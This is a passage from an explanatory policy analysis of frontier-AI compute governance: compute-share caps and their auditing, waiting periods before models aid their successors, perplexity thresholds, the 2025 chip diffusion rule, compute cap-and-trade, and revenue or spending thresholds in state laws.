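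The log also keeps the text, except where the company has promised a customer not to store it. For those customers, an auditor can see how much computing the company did but not what the model was asked to do.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion can decide whether a company complies. Suppose it uses 50,000 H100s for capabilities research and 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for customers. A Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100 by rated 8-bit speed, so research takes up 16% of the total, just over the cap. But the speed of running finished models often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory. If a measure based on memory speed put the Trainium2 at 0.9 of an H100, research would fall to 12% with no change in the data centre. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would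 at least make such choices visible. It would be safer for a regulator to set the ratios itself and use the same ones for every company.

The next step is to classify each job, partly with AI and partly by hand. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes training stronger models, producing or filtering data for them, experimenting with better algorithms, and using AI within the company for any of this. They accept that they can't define the boundary sharply, but they think it doesn't have to be sharp as long as a company can't gain much capability from the work it classifies as something else.

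This broad definition is harder to abuse than a narrow one, but it could hurt safety research. A safety team whose experiments happened to improve the company's models would compete with the capabilities teams for the same 15%. The August proposal avoids this problem by letting such work count as safety research as long as the company publishes the results.

The company also has to estimate how many of its chips were idle, such as those on standby, broken or newly delivered. In the example, idle chips make up 7% of the total, almost half the share the cap allows for capabilities research, so an auditor would need evidence that they were really idle.

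Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its compute shares, its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it classed as outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute were really going to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, but the chance would fall to 26% if the figure were 1%. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from its description.

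Companies could begin without a new law by putting these disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires. Larsen and Dean would later move them into financial reports or regulation, where a false statement carries heavier penalties. Starting this way is practical because President Trump opposes binding AI rules. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

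### How wrong an audit could be

Larsen and Dean say this basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors, but nobody has built such a system yet. If the 6% is a share of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. That error would weaken the slowdown but not cancel it, since the same company might use 66% if there were no rule.

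Larsen and Dean worry most about compute outside the company's own accounts and capabilities work that the company has miscategorized. The log covers only the machines the company reports. Because the leading developers rent much of their compute, an auditor could check the total against the cloud companies' records, but this would not reveal work that another firm did for the developer's benefit.

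Misclassified work is harder to deal with because it can happen without anyone lying. Once a cap applies, researchers have a reason to see their own projects as safety work, an example of Goodhart's law, and thousands of small decisions could shift the total. The disclosures might still improve behaviour, since a chief executive who is liable for the numbers has a strong reason to check them.

Auditors also need access, which companies have been reluctant to give in full. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access an employee has. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the promise has only partly survived because the companies want to protect trade secrets. An audit of all compute would reveal even more, including which experiments a company considers worth funding.

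### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers rules that don't count compute. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he asked companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He published a second part on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he now wants a law barring a much more capable model from helping to develop the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

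The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait before a new model can be used for AI research to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the process from running out of control and give people time to study each new model. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on its own models. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

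How much a waiting period slows development depends on how good the new model is:

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. The formula assumes that the research would take longer than the wait with only the old model. The table shows the delay to the next model under each of the three versions.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14 days | 90 days | 9 months (270 days) |
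|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 3 days | 18 days | 54 days |
| 2-fold | 7 days | 45 days | 135 days |
| 10-fold | 13 days | 81 days | 243 days |

A wait slows progress only a little if AI contributes little to research, and much more if a new model suddenly makes research faster. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule. Its modelling also suggests that a nine-month wait would slow progress less than limits on compute shares would while models are weak, and more once they are strong. But the wait can't delay each generation by more than its own length, and a company can meanwhile use as much compute as it likes with its older models.

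The rule looks easier to check than a compute share because it involves only a date and a list of models. But *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objects that a rate of self-improvement is invisible from outside. Amodei had cited the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a precedent. Satellites could count those missiles, but a data centre looks the same whether its models are training their successors or answering users' questions.

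Someone inside the company would therefore have to check which jobs used the new model and whether those jobs were safety work. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic does this for the 14-day trial. Larsen and Dean's log would help because it records which model each job used, and they suggest using it for this. A waiting period removes the need to convert chips into a common unit but still requires much of the same record-keeping.

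Amodei also proposed a broader limit, under which an agency could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to caps on compute but named no thresholds. Meanwhile, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if security and alignment haven't improved enough by then. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

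### A limit based on how well models predict text

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

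To define the thresholds, Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2, so a lower number is better. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ.

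In 2023, OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of capability, but there was no unit for measuring it. Perplexity would supply one. Its logarithm is the prediction error that scaling laws describe, so a developer can forecast perplexity before starting a large run. Unlike a count of FLOP, perplexity also reflects better algorithms, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate a multiplier for efficiency.

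Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so companies would need a common test. If the test text gets into the training data, the score improves even though the model is no smarter. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which have driven much of the recent progress, can also make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure how far a model's abilities exceed people's, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

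OpenAI's proposal would make the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does (its monitorability). This follows an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring they need before each threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes both. OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity over time, but it gave no level for any threshold and no date. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that appears in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

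### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Some critics expect these rules to favour the companies asking for them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its November stock market listing, can afford government tests, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait. A company still trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with much less money.

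Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which would protect small firms but not a challenger about to catch up. Fist and colleagues set five tests for any policy, one of which is that it should avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

Limiting the share of compute used for research favors established companies over new ones. A new company with no customers normally spends nearly all its compute on research, so a 15% cap, or a requirement to use 70% for customers, would stop it from developing the product it needs to attract customers. An established company can raise its research allowance by selling more, because every 85 chips it adds for customers let it use another 15 for research. Equal percentages also preserve existing differences between established companies. Under the 15% cap, OpenAI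 could have used about 261,000 H100e of its fleet at the end of 2025 for capabilities research, and SpaceXAI about 92,000.

An exemption for companies below a certain size would help newcomers, though the cap would apply once they reached that size. Larsen and Dean discuss limiting their rule to frontier companies. A cap on the amount of research compute, rather than its share, would treat newcomers more equally but be much stricter for the companies with the most chips.

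Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that other critics, including Representative Greg Casar, consider the proposals too weak and want an outright ban. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Would China overtake?

That fear is the most common objection to any American slowdown. Rodriguez recounts in *China's AI runs on American chips* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If so, a cap that delays American progress by a year looks too risky.

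Part of China's progress in AI comes from training on the outputs of American models and adopting methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't do this. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and others had already laid out how the United States might pace AI, but ChinaTalk found that nobody had worked out how Chinese AI would respond. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project reached a similar view in August, estimating that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely.

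The gap in compute supports this conclusion. Rodriguez estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. If companies in both countries used 66% of their compute for capabilities research and only the American companies then cut their share to 15%, the American companies would still have about 3.6 times as much research compute as the Chinese ones. These estimates support a slowdown of about a year but not an indefinite one, because Chinese companies would keep advancing and would eventually have less to gain from following.

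Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that better estimates will settle the question. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make a slowdown acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. Many took China's strengths in other areas as signs that it was catching up in AI, even though its models stayed months behind on benchmarks. If no lead ever seems large enough, a slowdown that depends on one will never begin, and the effort to widen the lead will speed up American AI.

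## Limits on where compute sits: the American diffusion rule of 2025

America's lead over China depends partly on how compute is spread between the two countries. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, to control that spread directly. It limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration withdrew it two days before that deadline. Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked, but its text shows what a regulator has to count to control who has compute.

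Earlier American controls mainly concerned China and a few other countries. The new rule also set how many chips everyone else could buy, where they could install them and how they had to secure them, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an assessment by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to anywhere in the world. The Bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, then treated three groups of countries differently:

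| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Companies based there could usually buy chips without a licence, after promising not to pass them on |
| Restricted | China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, plus Macau | The Bureau would normally refuse a licence |
| Middle | All other countries | The Bureau would normally grant licences up to a national limit, then refuse them |

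The group depended on where the chips would go and where the company's ultimate parent had its headquarters. The German subsidiary of a Chinese company would therefore have counted as Chinese. The Bureau included this test because, according to press reports, Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

To be trusted, a country needed a government with measures against diversion (the transfer of chips to buyers the United States wanted to exclude) and companies that were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the trusted list. Poland and Austria were in the middle group, although goods normally move freely between them and Germany, which was on the list.

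### What an allocation was worth

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same score either way. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could have 790 million TPP in total up to the end of 2027:

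790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100e

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) also puts the limit at roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double this limit by giving the United States assurances about security, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

If a country put its whole allocation into one cluster and ran it at half its rated speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about four months, though few countries would have given all their chips to one developer. The Bureau intended the allocation to let these countries build any model short of the frontier, but a limit on chips can't cap the size of the largest model, because a smaller cluster can run for longer.

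The national limit also left out a lot of compute. Chips below a performance threshold didn't count, and Rhodium Group notes that these included Nvidia's H20. TPP also ignores memory speed, so it can understate a chip's value for inference. Small orders didn't count either, because they needed no licence and the Bureau counted only licensed chips. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s, so thirty buyers could have added about 50,000 H100s in a year.

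Data-centre companies could get much more by accepting security conditions and applying for an authorisation. A "national" authorisation gave a company its own allocation in each country where it operated, which rose over time:

| Date | Limit per company in each country (million TPP) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
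| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, authorised companies' chips didn't count toward the national limit. By 2027, a single authorised company could have held more than six times as much compute in a country as all the unauthorised buyers there combined could license. The low national limit would have given companies a strong incentive to accept the security conditions, as the Bureau intended.

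The schedule rises eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year, so this part of the rule limited growth as well as spread. The Bureau set the amounts to stay about twelve months behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. That implies it expected a frontier cluster of about 270,000 H100e at the end of 2025, when Amazon's Indiana campus held 470,000. By autumn 2026 Colossus 2 had 1.5 million, nearly five times the limit for 2027. The comparison is rough, because a developer need not use a whole campus for one training run. Even so, authorised companies would probably have fallen more than a year behind. The Bureau planned yearly reviews only for the allocations after 2027.

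### Limits on the share of a company's fleet

Companies based in trusted countries could apply for a broader, "universal" authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the restricted group. The limits under this authorisation were percentages rather than fixed amounts. A company could place up to 25% of the AI computing power it owned outside the trusted countries, with no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

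Suppose an American company owns a million H100e. It could put up to 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-group countries. No single middle-group country could host more than 70,000, so the company would have to build in at least four of them to use the full 250,000.

These percentages allowed the largest owners to place the most chips abroad. If Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of all those sold, it could have placed 350,000 in one middle-group country. A company with 100,000 could have placed only 7,000. The rule also didn't limit how many authorised companies could operate in the same country, so it set no ceiling on a country's total compute and mainly controlled who owned the chips there.

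Using a share also requires the regulator to know about all of a company's chips, not just the ones it exports. In the example, if the company retired 100,000 chips at home, its share in middle-group countries would rise from 25% to almost 28% without any chip crossing a border. It could lower the share again by building more at home. The rule therefore gave American companies a reason to expand in the United States before expanding abroad. That incentive suited the Bureau's aim of keeping the country ahead but did nothing to slow the growth of compute.

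### Withdrawal and what replaced it

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The Bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

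These objections had little to do with how well the rule measured compute. Almost any rule on how compute is spread across countries strains diplomatic relations, because it requires ranking them. A limit on the size of a training run can apply equally to everyone, which makes it easier to defend to allies.

Despite the withdrawal, the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations in April 2026, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), but the government enforced it only for certain groups of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy for China and Macau in January 2026. It now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. The bandwidth limit covers memory speed, which TPP does not measure. Both limits apply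 to a single chip rather than a country's total.

The Trump administration has meanwhile promoted exports through its American AI Exports Program, under which companies offer foreign buyers packages of American chips, models and applications. The programme is meant to influence whose technology other countries use rather than how much compute they have. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes it as in some ways an alternative to the diffusion rule, but with the sole aim of increasing exports. The government accepted proposals from April to June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

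### Owners, operators and users

A rule on spread has to assign each chip to somebody. An American cloud company might own chips in a Norwegian data centre and rent them to a French developer to train a model. That compute is American by owner, Norwegian by location and French by user.

The diffusion rule started from the owner, who had to apply for the authorisation. If a different company operated the chips, it needed an authorisation too. This choice is practical, because an owner has purchase records and can control who gets the hardware, but it can give a misleading picture of who has AI capability. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the best public data, show how large the difference can be:

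| Company or group | Share of world AI compute as owner | Share as user |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | about 10% (Google DeepMind only) |
| OpenAI | close to zero | about 11% |
| Anthropic | close to zero | about 7% |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% | unknown |

The shares by use are fractions of the 16 million H100e that were probably running. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, so a limit on the share of its own chips that a company could place abroad would barely have affected OpenAI and would instead have affected its cloud suppliers.

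The ownership figures start from estimates of chips sold, because no public register records where every chip is. They leave out smuggled and rented chips, so they understate how much compute Chinese companies can use. They also sort chips by the owner's nationality, so a regulator can't use them to work out how much compute is in each country.

A licensing system could have filled some of these gaps. The Bureau wanted a worldwide licensing requirement partly so the government would know where advanced chips were, who had them and what they were for. That is a good argument for worldwide licensing even if the national limits were too strict.

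### Resale and remote access

The Bureau planned to track each national limit by adding up the TPP on the licences it approved, with purchase orders as evidence. This total measured sales, but the limit applied to installed chips, so the rule stopped counting chips that were lost, damaged, broken, relocated or resold.

This makes sense for a broken chip, which no longer provides any compute. But a resold chip still works, and if the regulator doesn't find out who has it, its compute is subtracted from one holder's total without being added to another's. The new owner was supposed to need permission too, but an unreported sale would not have appeared in the licence records. The longer chips stay useful and the more often they change hands, the less reliable a count of original sales is as a guide to where compute is.

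Remote access is a bigger problem because a developer can rent compute in another country over the internet without moving any chips, and allocations count chips only by owner or location. The rule dealt with part of this by requiring chip owners in trusted countries to promise not to rent outsiders enough compute to train a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau also warned American cloud companies to be careful when the local subsidiary of a foreign firm wanted to train such a model.

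That promise didn't cover smaller training runs or most inference. The cloud company would also have had to work out who controlled its customer and how much compute the customer was renting elsewhere, which it can't always see. To measure spread by user, a regulator would need records from every large cloud company, matched by customer.

The Bureau imposed no new limits on using models over the internet, because it wanted the rest of the world to benefit from advanced AI while the chips and the models' weights stayed in places it considered secure. A country with hardly any chips could therefore have used the best models as much as it could afford, but it would have depended on the companies that supplied them.

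### How capability spreads without chips

A limit on chips loses some of its effect as training a model of a given capability requires less compute. If that requirement falls threefold a year and training time stays the same, a model that took 50,000 H100s in January 2025 would take about 1,900 in January 2028. That is close to the 1,700 a single buyer could import each year without a licence. Ho and colleagues' range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year gives from about 8,600 chips down to about 340.

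The chip controls may have encouraged some of this progress. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that Chinese developers had a strong reason to find efficient methods because they couldn't get the best hardware. They point to DeepSeek, which activated only part of its model for each token and compressed the data the model keeps in memory while it runs. DeepSeek might have done this anyway, since every developer saves money by using less compute. But once it published its methods and models, developers elsewhere could use them without importing more chips.

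The Bureau took this into account in the rule's controls on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Bureau would normally have refused one for any country outside the trusted group. Models with published weights were exempt. So was any closed model less capable than the best published one, because an adversary could download the better model. The Bureau acknowledged that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

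But the leading developers benefit from better algorithms too. If efficiency improves equally for everyone, a company with thirty times as many chips can still do thirty times as much. Limits on chips can therefore preserve a lead for years, but they can only delay when other countries reach a particular dangerous capability. The Bureau mostly wanted a lead, and it planned to use the time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread.

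### Should compute have more holders or fewer?

People who worry about AI disagree about which direction a rule on spread should push. The case for fewer holders is partly arithmetic. If each holder of a dangerous capability has a 1% chance of misusing it or losing control of it in a given year, independently of the others, the yearly chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For five holders this is about 5%, and for fifty it is about 39%. The Bureau made a similar argument about theft. It saw some risk of diversion even with a vetted company in an allied country, and a thief who gets a model's weights can copy them indefinitely. If the leading developers wanted to slow down together, five could also negotiate terms and check on each other far more easily than fifty.

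This calculation treats every holder as equally dangerous, however much compute it has. Each of the fifty small holders might be able to do much less damage than one of the five large ones, and the other holders might be able to defend against it. The calculation also counts only accidents and misuse, so a world with a single holder looks safest.

Bornstein and Bedi worry about a handful of companies reaching artificial general intelligence first. They ask what happens when those companies' goals differ from the public's, and whether any government could still stop them. If several holders have similar amounts of compute, each has some ability to resist the others. Competition also gives customers and governments an alternative if one supplier raises prices, changes its terms or cuts them off. But rivalry gives each developer a reason to move faster, which the pacing proposals try to prevent.

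The diffusion rule favoured concentrating compute in certain countries and mostly did not address its concentration in certain companies. Someone who feared that a terrorist group would use a stolen model could have supported the rule, but it offered little protection against one American company or the American government gaining too much power, because it did not limit how much compute a company could hold in the United States. A rule against that danger would cap the largest company's share of compute, or the Herfindahl index.

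The two dangers also involve different amounts of compute. A malicious user may need only one capable model and enough chips to run it, while dominating everyone else takes a large part of the world's compute. A regulator could in principle restrict access to the most dangerous models and also stop any one owner from holding too large a share of the world's chips. These policies conflict mainly at the frontier, where each additional developer checks the power of the others but could also cause an accident.

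### Letting companies trade a limited amount of compute

Governments could also limit total compute and allocate it through a market. Bornstein and Bedi propose this for AI, modeled on the cap-and-trade systems that many countries apply to carbon emissions. They aim to reduce energy use and help smaller companies and academics, not to prevent dangerous models.

Each year a government would give large AI companies free allowances for the power they may use. A company could sell any unused allowance or save it for later years, but would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding its limit. The limit would cover only inference for customers, not training runs, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all computation for AI development would be harsh and would harm research.

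Their model describes a company that chooses how many FLOP to use, x. More computation reduces its models' errors but costs money:

benefit without trading = −x^(−k) − ax

Here a is the cost of one FLOP and k determines how quickly errors fall. The company does best at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With trading, it can also sell y FLOP of its allowance F at a price b, or buy more, in which case y is negative:

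benefit with trading = −x^(−k) − ax + by, where x + y ≤ F

The best choice is now x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). This is lower than before whenever b is above zero, because the company can't sell the FLOPs it uses. If k, a and b are all 1, use falls from 1 to about 0.71. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that their system provably reduces computation.

The proof takes the price as given, although a market would set it. If every company in the example were identical and received an allowance of 1, the amount it used before, each would want to sell 0.29 and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and every company would go back to using 1. To keep the price at 1, the government would have to cut the average allowance to 0.71. The reduction therefore comes from the government limiting allowances, and the model leaves out the hard decision of how many to issue.

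The proposed way of handing out allowances would make a firm limit difficult:

allowance = company's FLOP × benchmark power per FLOP × adjustment factor

The benchmark works more like an efficiency standard than a cap on compute, and the adjustment factor lets the government reward or penalise particular companies. A company that only meets the standard gets a large enough allowance to continue as before, and one that uses more FLOP this year can expect a larger allowance later. If every company halves its power per FLOP and the government halves the benchmark, they can all still perform as many operations as before. Bornstein and Bedi expect a falling benchmark to reduce total FLOP, but their formula doesn't imply this.

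It's also unclear how much computation the system would cover. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts take almost 10²⁷ FLOP a year, which is less than 1% of what its fleet at the end of 2025 could perform at full rated speed. They assume short answers and acknowledge that reasoning models probably use more, so the true share is likely higher.

A government could instead fix the total and distribute it as tradable allowances in set shares. Trading would then determine how compute is spread across companies, which might not favour small ones. In the model, the amount a company uses depends on its costs, its returns and the market price, not on how many allowances it received. A start-up could sell extra allowances and spend the money on research or staff, but the compute would go to whoever could earn the most from it. If that were always the largest company, it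 could end up with most of the permitted compute even under a firm cap, unless the government also limited how many allowances each company could hold.

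## Thresholds on the developer: spending and revenue

A government can also use an entity-based threshold, which selects developers by their spending or revenue. The regulator then doesn't have to count the operations behind each model or trace who owns which chips. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Ball, who had criticised compute thresholds a year earlier, and Ramakrishnan would regulate the five to ten American companies that develop the most advanced AI, and the law would address the risks of all their work at the frontier.

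### Risks that depend on the whole company

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own models. A developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such failures. A law that only sets requirements for models would not cover this conduct.

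Combining models can also create danger. Suppose a company's best model is a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a much weaker model has some. Testing each model alone could miss what the two could do together. Hundreds of small models working in parallel could also be dangerous, even if none took enough compute to exceed a threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates partly by size, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products need approval one by one. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Like bank products, AI services can become riskier after release, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new weaknesses. A law that regulates companies could require them to report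 regularly on any major new capability in the models they are training, storing or running. Lawmakers then wouldn't have to define how much a developer must change a model before it counts as new.

These are good reasons to regulate a company's conduct, but they don't settle which companies the law should cover. As Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, a law could apply to any developer that has trained one model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then regulate everything that developer does.

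### Why spending might be a better trigger

One sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute, or require both a large model and a large budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold because they think training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, could outperform many frontier models at maths and coding but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A spending threshold would cover it because OpenAI developed it. Research spending also includes experiments and unreleased models, which one model's training compute leaves out. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly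 than the companies' methods, so legislators without technical training could keep the law up to date.

They are wary of using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities. A spending test avoids this problem but gives a company spending just under $1 billion a reason to postpone some research. Ball's earlier point that banks want to grow anyway applies to AI companies' revenue, but research spending, like compute, is a cost these companies would rather reduce.

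### How recent rules combine the tests

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) uses compute and revenue together. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model above the state's compute threshold, and a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

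All frontier developers must report on new models and safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Large ones must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on the risks of models they use internally. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act.

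The $500 million revenue threshold was a political compromise. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million, and *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Illinois' SB 315 also has a $500 million revenue threshold.

New York began with a test based on the cost of compute. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, covered developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. A model counted as frontier if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. According to JD Supra, a distilled model also qualified if its compute cost more than $5 million. But a company that distilled one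 model for $6 million and trained nothing else would still have been far below the $100 million threshold for developers.

The amount of compute needed to reach a dollar threshold also changes with the price of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5×10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of $490 million, or about $98 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. At that price, New York's two tests for a frontier model were nearly equivalent. If the price had then halved, a new model would have needed about 2×10²⁶ FLOP to reach the cost threshold.

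Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to revise it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the compute-cost test with California's revenue test and removed the distillation clause. Revenue can fall, unlike total past spending, so a company can leave the top tier after a bad year under the new test. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

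In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed another combination of thresholds, mainly for the federal government. It would cover a developer that builds models requiring more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI R&D. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation and have an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois but that transparency is no longer enough. The company's framework would add outside evaluation and some way for the government to block or deter the release of dangerous models. The choice of which developers to cover therefore matters more under this framework than under the state laws.

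### Four invented developers

The differences are easier to see with examples. The compute costs below use the price implied by the Grok 4 estimate.

| | Large laboratory | New entrant | Open-weight group | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (FLOP) | 5×10²⁶ | 2×10²⁶ | 1.5×10²⁶ | 2×10²⁶ by another firm, plus 10²⁴ |
| Annual revenue, all from AI | $20 billion | None | $10 million | $900 million |
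| Annual AI R&D | $15 billion | $2 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
| Own compute cost of frontier training | $2 billion | $200 million | $150 million | $1 million |

Six companies, each with billions in revenue, own equal shares of the open-weight group, which lets anyone download its models. The fine-tuner adapts another developer's model and sells the result.

| Rule | Large laboratory | New entrant | Open-weight group | Fine-tuner |
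|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's original act | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| California | Full duties | Lighter duties | Probably lighter duties | Probably missed |
| New York's amended act | Full duties | Lighter duties | Unclear | Probably missed |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Missed | Unclear |

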